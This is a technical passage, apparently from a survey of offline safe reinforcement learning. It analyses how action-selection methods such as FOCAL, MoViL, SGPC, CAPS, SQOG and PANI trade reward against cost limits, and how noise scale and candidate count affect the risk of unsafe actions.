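Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the critics give the estimates below. The last column is the chance that an action's true cost exceeds the limit, assuming each cost estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 and nothing else is known about the action.

| Candidate | Q_r | Q_c | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 8 | 16% |
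| A | 54 | 9 | 31% |
| B | 60 | 12 | 84% |
| C | 52 | 6 | 2% |
| D | 49 | 5 | 1% |

Four reasonable rules choose four different actions:

- **Hard filter:** discard actions with Q_c above 10, then take the highest Q_r. This picks A.
- **Excess penalty:** subtract 2 from Q_r for each unit of cost above 10, then take the highest score. This picks B, with 56 against 54 for A.
- **Baseline comparison:** keep only actions that are no worse than the baseline on both estimates, then take the highest Q_r. This picks C.
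- **Lowest cost:** take the lowest Q_c. This picks D.

The hard filter treats all costs below the limit the same, so it tends to choose actions just under the limit, where a small error matters most. Lowering the threshold to 8.5 would make it choose C.

With the excess penalty, a high enough reward can outweigh a violation. B scores highest until the penalty reaches 3 per unit. This threshold scales with the rewards, so doubling all rewards would raise it to 6.

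The more familiar Lagrangian score, Q_r − λQ_c, penalizes all cost, not only the excess. It picks B when λ is below 1.33, C when λ is between 1.33 and 3, and D above that. A filter can select actions that no value of λ would pick, such as A, which has the highest estimated reward within the limit. The Lagrangian score never picks A because choosing B and C equally often would have the same average cost as A and a higher average reward, 56.

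The baseline action always passes the baseline comparison, so this rule never needs a fallback. Errors that affect every action in a state equally cancel out. If the cost critic underestimates every action's cost by 5, A has a true cost of 14 and still passes the hard filter, while the baseline comparison chooses C. If the baseline is deterministic and both critics exactly predict future return and cost under the baseline, following this rule in every state gives a policy that is no worse than the baseline in either return or cost. But the rule ignores the cost limit, so a baseline with a cost of 30 would allow other actions with a cost of 30.

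Published versions of this rule, the advantage conditions described earlier, apply to the average over a policy's actions in each state. Nadjahi and colleagues place these conditions on reward, while Satija and colleagues place them on every objective, partly to protect users who weight the objectives badly.

A check on the average is easier to pass than a check on each action. In the example, a policy that takes B a third of the time and C otherwise has an expected reward of 54.7 and an expected cost of 8, so it passes even though B alone is over the limit. Applying the comparison to each sampled action seems a logical variant that nobody has published or tested.

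### FOCAL: filter every candidate

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, uses a hard filter with a feasibility critic. The agent proposes actions by feeding random lists z to its decoder. At each step, it does the following:

1. Set the noise scale to −V_h(s), but no lower than 0.1 and no higher than 1. The scale is therefore smallest in states that look close to a violation.
2. Draw 16 lists z from a normal distribution with that standard deviation, clip each number to between −0.5 and 0.5, and decode the lists into 16 actions.
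3. Keep the actions with Q_h ≤ 0 and take the one with the highest Q_r.
4. If no action passes, take the one with the lowest Q_h.

FOCAL uses the higher of two feasibility estimates and the lower of two reward estimates, so both errors lean towards caution.

Adding noise to z has an advantage over adding it to the action. In the earlier example, where drivers steered at −0.5 or 0.5 to avoid an obstacle, a well-trained decoder turns most values of z into one of those two manoeuvres, while adding noise to the average action mostly produces actions that still hit the obstacle.

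FOCAL is also fast, taking 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a simulated walking robot, including the simulation time. FISOR took about 18 seconds because its diffusion model needs several passes to produce an action.

With an exact feasibility critic and no randomness, the filter could keep choosing passing actions indefinitely, since each one leads to a state where some action passes again. To measure how far the learned critic falls short of this, Keswani and colleagues recorded whether it had passed each executed action and whether a violation followed later in the episode. The second and last columns below are calculated from their published error rates. The last column can be calculated because FOCAL executes a failing action only when all 16 candidates fail.

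| Task | Steps followed by a violation | Share of those steps where the critic passed the action | Share of safe steps where it rejected the action | Steps using the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0% | – | 9% | 9% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 0% | – | 20% | 20% |
| CarCircle | 16% | 13% | 22% | 33% |
| DroneRun | 13% | 26% | 32% | 38% |
| AntCircle | 26% | 22% | 31% | 43% |

The fallback is therefore part of FOCAL's normal operation. On the last three tasks, the agent ignored reward on at least a third of its steps, and most of those steps were not followed by a violation. With a better critic, the agent could probably earn more reward on these tasks from the same candidates.

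The errors in the third column are the dangerous ones, but not all of them are the critic's errors, because a safe action can be followed by a later mistake that causes a violation. The CarCircle figures are also puzzling, because FOCAL's average cost on that task is zero in the main results. Keswani and colleagues conclude that FOCAL cannot guarantee safety in every state.

### MoViL: leave the baseline alone unless it fails

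FOCAL compares 16 actions at every step. MoViL, Wang and Zhang's method, compares its default action with nine perturbed copies only when the estimated probability that the default is safe falls below 0.99.

If every action in a sequence of 100 only just passed the 0.99 threshold, the agent would have a 63% chance of leaving the safe set at some point, though most actions presumably score higher.

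MoViL does not require the chosen alternative to pass the check that the default failed. It chooses using only Q_c, a critic that estimates the cost of taking an action and then following the behaviour policy, not MoViL's own policy. If the logged drivers were reckless, the estimates will be too high for a careful agent. They can still rank the candidates usefully if the drivers' later behaviour inflates all the estimates by similar amounts.

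Wang and Zhang draw the nine perturbations once and reuse them at every step, which is also unusual. They multiply the perturbations by standard deviations that the cloned policy learned, which are the same in every state. The agent therefore always responds the same way to the same state, which makes it easier to test, but an unlucky draw is never replaced.

Suppose the cloned policy steers at 0, towards the obstacle, and the car must steer beyond 0.5 in either direction to miss it. If the learned standard deviation is 0.2, the chance that at least one of the nine copies steers far enough is 11%. An agent that draws fresh noise gets a new 11% chance at each step, but if the noise is fixed, 89% of trained agents never have a suitable candidate in this situation.

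Wang and Zhang compared three versions of the agent on eight simulated robot tasks:

- The cloned policy alone had the highest return, but its average cost was close to the limit.
- An agent that always took the lowest-cost candidate had a lower cost than the cloned policy, but a much lower return.
- The full method, which searches only when the check fails, had the lowest cost of all and a higher return than the agent that always searched.

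Searching for low-cost actions at every step produced more cost than searching occasionally. Wang and Zhang don't explain this, but there are two likely reasons. An agent that always takes the action with the lowest of ten noisy cost estimates will sometimes swap a safe action for one that only looks safer. Small, unnecessary changes may also lead the agent into states that the cloned policy never learned to handle.

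The result is good evidence for keeping an acceptable default, although it comes from averages over one group of tasks. It doesn't show that Q_c is the best way to choose among candidates once the default has failed. Wang and Zhang don't report testing the obvious alternative of choosing the candidate with the highest estimated probability of staying in the safe set.

### SGPC: search during training only

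A third design from 2026 uses the search to teach the policy and then discards it. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, start from the policy's current action a and generate small random changes Δa with a standard deviation of 0.1. They clip the results to the legal range, add "no change" to the list and choose the Δa that minimises

0.1 · ‖Δa‖₁ + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δa) − d)

where ‖Δa‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the action's components. This is an excess penalty with distance from the current action in place of reward. With a limit of 25, suppose that the current action has an estimated cost of 27. Leaving it alone scores 2. A change of size 0.1 that lowers the cost to 25.5 scores 0.51, and a change of size 0.3 that lowers it to 24 scores 0.03, so the last one wins. Distance has little weight here and mainly decides between candidates that are already within the limit. If the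 current action is within the limit, "no change" scores zero and nothing can beat it.

Training adds a term μ‖(a + Δa) − a‖₁ to the policy's loss, with a + Δa held fixed as a target, so that the policy moves towards the lower-cost action. The policy never executes a + Δa. The weight μ grows whenever the search finds an improvement and never shrinks, which is meant to prevent the oscillation that an ordinary Lagrange multiplier causes.

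SGPC learns online, by acting in a simulator and training on the data it stores in a replay buffer, so its results are evidence about the mechanism and not about offline learning. This matters particularly for the cost check. In practice, Liu and colleagues subtract from Q_c the gap between the critic's average estimate and the average cost that the policy has just incurred. An offline learner can't measure that incurred cost. It also gets no new data when the policy moves towards a target whose cost was underestimated.

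For the mechanism itself, the evidence is fairly good. These are the results on a walking robot with a cost limit of 25, using the algorithm SAC:

| Version | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier only | 917 | 26.4 |
| With the search, but no pull towards its result | 861 | 14.0 |
| Full SGPC | 2,831 | 1.5 |

The pull accounts for nearly all of the gain in return. On HalfCheetah, however, adding SGPC to the TD3 algorithm lowered the return from 2,186 to 1,998 and raised the cost from 9.9 to 15.6.

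Moving the search into training makes the deployed agent faster and lets the network average out random errors in individual targets. However, the deployed agent then has no safety check, so any systematic error in the cost critic becomes part of the policy. A designer could combine the two approaches by having a policy trained on such targets supply the default action for a filter like FOCAL's.

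### CAPS: switch between trained policies

Random noise produces many candidates that differ from the baseline in pointless ways. CAPS, from Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gets its candidates from several policies trained on the same log. The main version has just two, one trained to maximise reward and one to minimise cost. An ordinary offline algorithm trains both and keeps them close to the logged actions. At each step, CAPS asks both for an action, keeps those that satisfy

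Q_c(s, a) + cost so far ≤ d

and takes the one with the higher Q_r. If neither passes, it takes the one with the lower Q_c.

Including the cost so far corrects a flaw in the simpler check, Q_c ≤ d. Suppose the limit d is 10 and, early in a long drive, the expected remaining cost is 8 and barely falls from one step to the next. An action that adds a cost of 1 has Q_c = 9, so it passes at every step. After ten such steps, the car has reached the limit with a cost of 8 still expected. Under the rule in CAPS, the action's total is 9 at the first step, 10 at the second and 11 at the third, where it fails.

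The cost critic in CAPS estimates the cost of taking an action and then behaving as safely as possible. Chemingui and colleagues also tried separate critics that assumed the agent would continue with whichever policy had proposed the action. These critics often estimated that every action would exceed the cost limit, so the agent kept using the fallback and earned little reward. Replacing only the reward critic in this way made little difference. This fits the earlier point that reward estimates need only rank actions, while cost estimates must be accurate.

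If the cost critic is exact and the cost-minimising policy is optimal, the expected cost from step t onwards is at most

max(V_c(s), d − cost so far) + (T − t)ε

Here V_c(s) is the lowest achievable cost from the current state, T is the length of the episode, and ε is the largest difference in lowest achievable cost between two states that the same action can lead to. Without randomness, ε is zero and the guarantee is the best possible. In traffic, where the same lane change may or may not end in a collision, ε could easily be 1, and the term containing ε then adds 1,000 to the bound over a drive of 1,000 steps. Brahmanage and Kumar's budget rule avoids this term.

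The better version of CAPS kept its average cost within the limit on 34 of 38 benchmark tasks. With limits of 10 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the others, the number of tasks fell to 18. A designer can change the limit without retraining because only the filter uses it.

The two policies share most of a network, which seems to work against the theory, although Chemingui and colleagues found that it improved performance overall. In the CarGoal1 navigation task, the cost-minimising policy had a cost near zero when trained separately with one of the two offline algorithms. With the shared network, its cost rose to about 20 and its normalised return rose from about −0.1 to 0.33. They present this as a better balance, which it probably is for typical use. But this policy is also the fallback, and the strictest limit in their main tests on such tasks was 20, so an agent that switched to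 it late would have no margin left under that limit.

### CDSA: push the action towards the data

Another alternative to random noise is to calculate a single correction. CDSA, by Liu, Yang and Li (2024), in *CDSA*, takes the action a₀ of any trained offline policy and changes it to

a = a₀ + K₁a₁ + K₂a₂

The first correction, a₁, is the score, which DRCORL also uses during training to pull the policy towards commonly logged actions. If logged steering in some state is normally distributed with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, and the policy proposes 0.3, the score is −(0.3 − 0.1)/0.05² = −80. Multiplying it by K₁ = 0.001 changes the steering by −0.08, to 0.22.

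The second correction moves the agent toward states that are more common in the log. One network estimates the change in state this requires, and another, an inverse dynamics model, predicts which action would produce that change. If the state is already as common as possible, the desired change is zero, and the inverse dynamics model returns the action that keeps the state as it is. That action need not be zero, so CDSA can alter an action that needs no correction.

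CDSA improved the scores of two offline algorithms on standard tasks, IQL by 12.7% and POR by 5.2%, without reducing safety. The conference version of *CDSA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 40.5% in success rates on maze tasks, mainly in the simpler mazes. The method does not require retraining the original policy, and one set of correction networks works for every policy trained on the same log.

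CDSA's main safety weakness is that it has no cost critic. It treats common actions as safe, so if most of the logged drivers were speeding, it would correct a careful driver towards speeding. Its output could still be another candidate in the procedure at the start of this section, where a cost or feasibility critic could reject it.

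## How far from the baseline to search

The noise scale σ sets how far candidate actions are from the baseline action. If σ is too small, the candidates are too similar to the baseline action to improve on it much. If σ is too large, many of them fall in regions where the critics were trained on little data.

### Distance and predicted cost

When the noise has standard deviation σ in each of m action dimensions, the squared distance from the baseline averages mσ², so a typical candidate moves by about σ√m. At σ = 0.1, that is 0.14 for a car with steering and acceleration, and 0.28 for a robot with eight motors. The chance of moving by less than 0.1 also falls, from 39% in two dimensions to 0.2% in eight. A designer who reuses the car's σ for the robot therefore searches about twice as far from the baseline, even though each motor command changes by the same amount.

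To turn distance into cost, suppose that the cost critic is L-Lipschitz in the action. A move of length δ then raises the predicted cost by at most Lδ, so every action within

(d − Q_c(s, b)) / L

of the baseline action b still passes the check Q_c ≤ d. With a limit of 10, a baseline cost of 6 and L = 20, this radius is 0.2, which is the typical displacement at σ = 0.1 in four dimensions. About 41% of candidates still land further out, where they may or may not pass. Keeping 95% of them inside the radius would take a σ of about 0.065.

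The radius depends on the state. It falls to 0.025 if the baseline's cost is 9.5. If the baseline's cost is 14, the same argument gives a minimum distance of 0.2, because no closer action can pass. A fixed σ can therefore be too wide in one state and too narrow in another.

This calculation bounds the critic's predicted cost, not the true cost. Suppose steering towards a barrier raises the true cost by 80 per unit, but the log contains few drives near the barrier, and the critic's estimate rises by only 20 per unit. From a starting cost of 6, the true cost reaches the limit of 10 after a move of 0.05, while the critic's estimate stays within the limit for moves up to 0.2. Training a smoother critic lowers L and widens the radius without making any action safer.

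### One draw near a boundary

A one-dimensional example shows how a larger σ can help and hurt. The baseline action is 0, the reward equals the action, and every action above 0.3 is unsafe. The agent draws one candidate from a normal distribution centered at 0. In the last column below, the agent has a perfect safety check and takes the candidate only if it is safe and better than the baseline.

| σ | Chance that the candidate is unsafe | Chance that it is safe and better | Average gain in reward |
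|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.039 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 34% | 0.047 |
| 1 | 38% | 12% | 0.018 |

The gain peaks at 0.054 when σ is about 0.19, a little under two thirds of the distance to the boundary, but the risk keeps rising with σ. Beyond that peak, a wider search wastes too many draws on unsafe actions, even with a perfect check. With a check that wrongly passes a fifth of unsafe actions, the agent would act unsafely on 3% of steps at σ = 0.3 and 8% at σ = 1. The risk is higher still for an agent that draws many candidates and takes the most attractive one.

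### SGPC over a 25-fold range of σ

SGPC, the online method that searches near the current policy during training, provides the most direct test of σ in action space. Liu and colleagues trained it with three values of σ, using SAC and TD3 as the underlying algorithms. The table gives the average return over five training runs, with the average cost in brackets. The cost limit was 25.

| Algorithm and task | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
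|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Hopper | 980 (4.1) | 1,121 (4.0) | 1,030 (0.0) |
| SAC, Walker2d | 2,861 (5.6) | 2,831 (1.5) | 2,873 (0.1) |
| SAC, PointGoal1 | 19.0 (6.5) | 25.6 (12.6) | 24.0 (12.4) |
| TD3, Hopper | 839 (9.9) | 827 (0.7) | 883 (6.6) |
| TD3, Walker2d | 2,755 (13.8) | 2,851 (11.7) | 2,773 (14.0) |
| TD3, PointGoal1 | 23.3 (13.0) | 23.3 (9.6) | 23.3 (12.1) |

Liu and colleagues describe SGPC as "relatively insensitive" to σ, and the table supports this. Every average cost is well under the limit, and neither return nor cost consistently rises or falls as σ increases. The costs for TD3 on Hopper differ by less than their standard deviations at σ = 0.02 and 0.5, which are about 15. The one low return, 19.0 on PointGoal1, has a standard deviation of 9.9, about what one failed run in five would produce.

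σ matters for an agent that searches near a fixed baseline, even if it has little effect in SGPC. In SGPC, σ limits the length of one training step. The policy moves towards the chosen action, and the next search starts from the updated policy, so many short steps can cover the same distance as a few long ones. An offline agent that adds noise to a fixed baseline has to find a good action in a single step, and it gets no new data to correct its cost critic.

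### FOCAL's variable scale

FOCAL, the offline method that decodes random lists z into 16 candidate actions, searches less widely as the estimated danger rises:

σ_z(s) = clip(−V_h(s), σ_min, 1), with σ_min = 0.1

The rule assigns the minimum, 0.1, to any state that the critic rates as infeasible. In practice, it often assigns either the minimum or the maximum, 1. Keswani and colleagues found that 39% of the states visited on Hopper got the minimum and 11% got the maximum, compared with 22% and 39% on DroneRun.

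The table compares this rule with three fixed scales, all with the same 16 candidates and feasibility filter. Each entry gives normalised return, with normalised cost in brackets.

| Scale σ_z | AntVelocity | CarGoal1 | CarRun | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.76 (0.00) | 0.62 (1.63) | 0.82 (0.00) | 0.56 (0.80) |
| 0.5 | 0.77 (0.00) | 0.62 (1.36) | 0.82 (0.00) | 0.56 (1.26) |
| 0.1 | 0.74 (0.00) | 0.59 (1.43) | 0.75 (0.00) | 0.58 (1.33) |
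| Variable | 0.81 (0.00) | 0.61 (0.80) | 0.83 (0.00) | 0.58 (0.58) |

The variable scale is the only setting that stays within the limit on all four tasks, and on each task no fixed scale that stays within the limit earns more reward. Surprisingly, narrowing the search did not make the agent safer. On DroneRun, the narrowest fixed scale had the highest cost. A narrow search gives the filter 16 similar actions, and if one of them is unsafe, the others probably are too.

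The evidence for the variable scale is suggestive at best. Across only three training runs, the variable scale's cost had a standard deviation of 0.33 on CarGoal1 and 0.38 on DroneRun. The difference on DroneRun (0.58 versus 0.80) could easily be chance, but the difference on CarGoal1 (0.80 versus 1.36) is more convincing.

The fixed scales also differ less than their nominal values do, because FOCAL clips the numbers in z at −0.5 and 0.5. After clipping, nominal scales of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 have actual standard deviations of 0.43, 0.36 and 0.10. The experiment therefore compares two similar wide searches with a narrow one, and the variable rule has little effect when it changes the scale between 0.5 and 1.

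### Why latent noise has different units

FOCAL's smallest scale and SGPC's default are both 0.1, but SGPC adds noise to the action itself, while FOCAL draws 32 latent numbers and its decoder determines how far the action moves. A simple decoder with one latent number might be a = μ + kz, where k reflects how much the logged drivers varied in that state. At σ_z = 0.5, ignoring clipping, the steering would have a standard deviation of 0.05 where k = 0.1 and 0.25 where k = 0.5. Latent noise therefore moves the action further in states where the drivers varied more, and hardly at all where they agreed. A fair comparison with action noise would need to use the distances between the decoded actions.

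This automatic adjustment is useful, but it complicates the case for shrinking the scale near danger. The Lipschitz calculation supports shrinking it, because a state close to a violation has a small margin and the agent should not move far from the default action. But if the default action is unsafe, the agent has to move a minimum distance to reach a safe one, and FOCAL searches the shortest distance in those states.

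Small values of z may not decode to typical actions. In the earlier example, logged drivers avoided an obstacle by steering at −0.5 or 0.5. Suppose that one latent number z sets the steering through a = 0.5 · tanh(10z), which switches smoothly from one side to the other around z = 0, and that the car must steer by at least 0.4 in either direction to miss the obstacle. The share of draws that steer too little is 9% at σ_z = 1 and 73% at σ_z = 0.1. The filter can still pick one of the remaining draws, but only if the feasibility critic identifies it as safe. FOCAL's training pushes actions in dangerous states towards lower estimated hazard, which may prevent small values of z from decoding to such unsafe steering. The results above don't show whether it does, because they average over all states.

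### Noise during critic training

Critics are least reliable away from logged actions, so another use of noise is to train them there. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, add noise η to each logged action and train the reward critic to give the noisy action the same value as the original. Their algorithm, SQOG, adds this term to the usual Bellman loss:

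β · (Q_r(s, a + η) − Q_r(s, a))²

Training holds Q_r(s, a) fixed in this term, so the term only moves the neighbouring action's estimate toward the logged action's. The weight β is usually 0.5.

Yao and colleagues varied the noise's standard deviation and clipping range together. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-replay" logs contain the more varied data from its training.

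| Log | No noise | 0.2, clipped at 0.3 | 0.6, clipped at 0.5 | 1.0, clipped at 0.7 | 2.0, clipped at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 51.2 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 53.1 | 51.7 |
| Hopper, medium | 1.5 | 67.2 | 100.6 | 94.5 | 79.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 48.3 | 58.9 | 82.9 | 86.0 | 82.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 49.2 | 47.8 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 35.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 22.3 | 19.4 | 100.9 | 24.3 | 27.1 |
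| Walker2d, medium-replay | 12.2 | 56.8 | 88.3 | 90.1 | 60.6 |

Some noise helped on five of the six logs and on two tasks in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, every increase in noise lowered the score. Yao and colleagues suggest that this log was already varied enough, so the noise only made good estimates worse.

The gains look larger than they are because the comparison without noise is weak. SQOG trains its policy with the TD3+BC loss but gives the reward term a weight of 150, where TD3+BC uses 2.5. Without noise, little keeps the policy close to the logged actions, which probably explains why it scores 1.5 on Hopper medium, where ordinary TD3+BC scores 59.3. Adding noise to the critic thus partly replaces the constraint that the larger reward weight weakens.

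The table also can't separate the effect of the noise's standard deviation from the effect of clipping. At the default standard deviation of 0.6, with clipping at 0.5, 40% of the noise values are exactly −0.5 or 0.5, a shift equal to a quarter of the action range of −1 to 1. The shape of the noise also matters, since uniform noise over the same range averaged 49.9 on these six logs, compared with 79.7 for the default. On Hopper medium-replay, the settings on either side of the default score less than a quarter as much as the default, and an offline user has no simulator for finding this out.

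SQOG's term would be dangerous in a cost critic. If a logged action is safe and the true safety boundary is 0.3 away, noise of 0.5 would train the critic to assign the same low cost to an action beyond the boundary.

### Penalising the noise

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection*, avoid treating neighbours as equals. Their method, PANI, replaces the logged action a with a noisy version a′ and subtracts the squared distance from the Bellman target y:

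target for Q_r(s, a′) = y − ‖a − a′‖²

A move of 0.2 lowers the target by 0.04, and a move of 1 lowers it by 1. The penalty has no scaling factor in this form, so multiplying all rewards by ten makes it ten times weaker relative to the rewards.

Oh and Lee prove that a critic that minimises this loss gives the exact action values for a different problem, which they call the noisy action MDP. When an agent takes a′ in that problem, the environment randomly selects one of the actions logged for that state, favouring common ones and those close to a′. The agent then moves to the selected action's next state and receives its reward minus the squared distance between the two actions.

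A worked example shows what the noise level does here. Suppose that legal actions run from −2 to 2, that the log contains −1 with a reward of 0 and 1 with a reward of 1, equally often, and that the episode ends after one action. With normally distributed noise, the exact values in the noisy problem are:

| Action | Value at σ = 0.5 | Value at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logged) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
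| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

At σ = 0.5, the logged action is the best choice. At σ = 1, an action of 1.25 looks better, although it isn't in the data. With this much noise, an action of 1 could be −1 with noise added, which lowers its estimated value. Moving further from −1 makes this less likely, and that raises the estimate by more than the distance penalty lowers it. Too much noise therefore brings back the overestimation that PANI is meant to remove.

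Oh and Lee prove that as the noise level σ approaches zero, the best policy in the noisy problem takes only logged actions. In practice, however, if σ is too small, training almost never samples actions far from the log, so the network's estimates for those actions stay uncorrected. Oh and Lee's bound on the difference in return between the real and noisy problems gives little help in choosing σ. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and transition probabilities that differ by an average of 1%, one term of the bound alone is 198, while no discounted return can exceed 100.

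PANI therefore mixes noise levels. For each sample, it draws a level t between σ and 1, evenly on a logarithmic scale. With probability t, it picks a uniformly random legal action, and otherwise it adds normal noise with standard deviation t. At σ = 0.01, about a fifth of the samples are uniformly random and half use a t below 0.1. This mixture was less sensitive to the choice of σ than plain normal noise or the more sharply peaked Laplace noise.

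PANI with TD3 averaged 90.2 on nine standard robot logs, compared with 72.1 for TD3+BC, and took only 3% longer to train than TD3 alone. Its critics were also much less likely to score arbitrary actions above logged ones. On Hopper medium, a uniformly random action outscored the logged one 4% of the time under PANI, compared with 38% under TD3+BC. This is good evidence about distant actions but weaker evidence about a nearby search, because a random action for Hopper's three motors is typically at least 1 away from the logged one, five times the radius in the Lipschitz example.

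The best noise level depended on the log. High noise worked best on expert logs, which contain little variety. For logs from random policies or from a whole training run, low noise worked best, and it preserved the distinctions between actions that the data already covered. SQOG's results on HalfCheetah medium-replay fit this pattern, but those on Hopper medium-replay don't. Oh and Lee acknowledge that the noise level is still hard to choose without prior knowledge of the dataset.

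### How far to trust a critic

Yao and colleagues propose a boundary for trusting a critic: the convex hull of the logged state-action pairs, plus a margin around it. The hull contains every weighted average of logged pairs. For a point at distance d₀ from the nearest logged pair, they bound the difference between the critic's two estimates by a constant times

√(size · d₀) + 2d₀

where "size" is the length of the shorter of the two state-action vectors. The bound assumes an extremely wide network with two layers. They call it a safety guarantee, but it has the same weakness as the Lipschitz radius, since it limits how much the estimate changes and not how wrong it is.

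An action inside the hull can also be physically unsafe. In the obstacle example, steering at 0 lies in the middle of the hull and causes a collision. Interpolating between two safe actions is reasonable only when the outcome changes gradually between them.

It can work well in such cases. Yao and colleagues trained critics on a million steps of a simulated double pendulum with a one-dimensional action, and measured true returns by running 1,000 simulations for each of many actions in two common states. SQOG's estimates followed the true curve in most of the gaps between logged actions, where TD3+BC's did not. However, Yao and colleagues rescaled the values before comparing them, so the test shows only that SQOG got the shape of the curve right, which is enough for a reward critic but not for a cost critic.

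PANI's penalty could also be used to make cost estimates more cautious, though Oh and Lee tested it only on reward critics. Adding κ‖a − a′‖² to the cost target would make estimated cost rise with distance from the logged action. If there is little noise, the logged action's estimated cost is 6, the limit is 10 and κ = 100, this would rule out every action more than √(4/100) = 0.2 away. Unlike the Lipschitz radius, this radius doesn't grow when the network is smooth. But someone still has to choose κ, and a value that suits an empty road may be far too small beside a barrier.

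## How many candidates to compare

The noise scale σ sets how far from the baseline an agent samples actions, and the sample size N sets how many it compares. MoViL compares 10 actions, FOCAL 16, and SGPC 16 or 64 depending on the task. A larger sample is more likely to include a safe action, but also more likely to include one that the critics badly misjudge. A rule that picks the candidate they rate best will tend to pick the misjudged action.

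### Rare safe actions and rare mistakes

Suppose that each draw has an independent chance p of landing in some region of the action space. At least one of N draws then lands there with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

The region could contain the safe actions in a dangerous state, or it could be a small pocket of bad actions that the critics wrongly rate as safe and rewarding. The table assumes that 10% of draws are safe and 1% fall in such a pocket. The next subsection uses the last column.

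| N | Finds a safe action | Finds a misjudged action | Expected largest of N standard normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 2.3 |

Going from 16 to 64 candidates removes nearly all of the remaining risk that none is safe, but it triples the chance of finding the pocket. Adding candidates beyond 64 can only do harm in this example, because the list almost always contains a safe action already.

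The best N can be small. Suppose that the critic is exact for ordinary candidates, whose true rewards vary around the baseline's with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that an action in the pocket has a true reward 10 below the baseline's but always gets the highest estimate. The average gain over the baseline is then 0.6 with 4 candidates, about zero with 16 and −3.5 with 64.

The number of candidates N needed to find a safe action depends on p, the probability that a sampled candidate is safe. If p is 10%, for example, 29 independent draws have a 95% chance of including at least one safe action. A designer working offline can only estimate p by counting how many candidates pass the safety check in logged states, and that count includes any unsafe candidates that the critic fails to detect.

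### The optimizer's curse

Picking the action with the highest estimated value causes trouble even when the critic is right on average for every action. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The chosen action turns out worse than its estimate on average, because an action is more likely to be chosen when the critic overestimates it.

If N candidates are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high on average by the amount in the last column of the table. This excess grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N), so going from 16 to 64 candidates adds only about 0.6.

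Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the curse milder. If their true rewards and the prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner among 16 candidates looks 2.5 better than average but is 1.25 better. Among 64, it looks 3.3 better and is 1.7 better. Only half of the predicted gain is real, but the real gain still grows with the number of candidates. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the predicted gain is real.

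For reward, selection bias alone is mostly a reason to distrust the chosen action's predicted reward. It makes the chosen action worse than an average candidate only when large overestimates fall mainly on bad actions, as in the pocket example. This is a realistic concern offline because the data can be sparse.

Errors in the cost estimates matter more, since the agent compares each estimate with a fixed limit. One remedy is to make the check stricter as the list grows. Suppose that cost errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 and the true limit is 10. To keep the chance of passing any over-limit candidate below 10%, the agent can divide the 10% equally among the candidates, which works however their errors are correlated. The check then uses a limit of 7.4 for one candidate, 5.0 for 16 and 4.1 for 64. FOCAL does not adjust its check in this way.

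### Width and number together

The earlier one-dimensional example shows how σ and N interact. The baseline action is 0, the reward equals the action, and every action above 0.3 is unsafe. The agent now draws N candidates and takes the highest-reward candidate that passes the check, or keeps the baseline action if no passing candidate has a higher reward. Suppose the check passes every safe candidate, and each unsafe candidate has an independent 10% chance of passing. Every unsafe action has a higher reward than every safe one, so the agent acts unsafely if even one unsafe candidate passes.

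| σ | N | Chance of an unsafe action | Average reward with a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.2% | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 0.9% | 0.226 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.6% | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 23% | 0.238 |
| 0.3 | 64 | 64% | 0.282 |

Even with a check that catches 90% of unsafe candidates, an agent that compares 64 candidates at σ = 0.3 acts unsafely on most steps. Narrowing the search by reducing σ helps far more than comparing fewer candidates. With σ = 0.1 and 64 candidates, the agent could earn 95% of the reward available with σ = 0.3 and 16 candidates, at less than a twentieth of the risk.

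Even the small risks add up over a drive. If misses are independent from step to step, an agent with a 0.2% risk per step has a 19% chance of acting unsafely at least once over 100 steps in states like this one.

A narrow search with many candidates works well here because the baseline is safe and better actions are close by. If the baseline is unsafe and the nearest safe action is 0.5 away in one direction, 64 draws at σ = 0.1 have almost no chance of reaching it. At σ = 0.3, at least one of 16 draws reaches it 54% of the time. Adding candidates is much less effective than widening the search in such a state. To double how far the furthest of 16 draws typically reaches in a given direction, we can either double σ or increase the number of candidates to about 3,000.

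### When critic errors are correlated

The table assumes that the check's errors are independent across candidates. But a neural network gives similar actions similar estimates, so if the check misses one unsafe candidate, it will probably miss nearby ones too.

At the opposite extreme, the check misses every unsafe candidate in 10% of states and none in the rest. With σ = 0.3, the chance of an unsafe action is still 1.6% for one candidate, but only 9% for 16 and 10% for 64. The risk can't exceed 10%, since the agent is safe wherever the check works. But the mistakes now come in clusters. In a state where the check fails, an agent with 16 candidates acts unsafely 94% of the time, and drawing new candidates at the next step doesn't help if the next state is similar.

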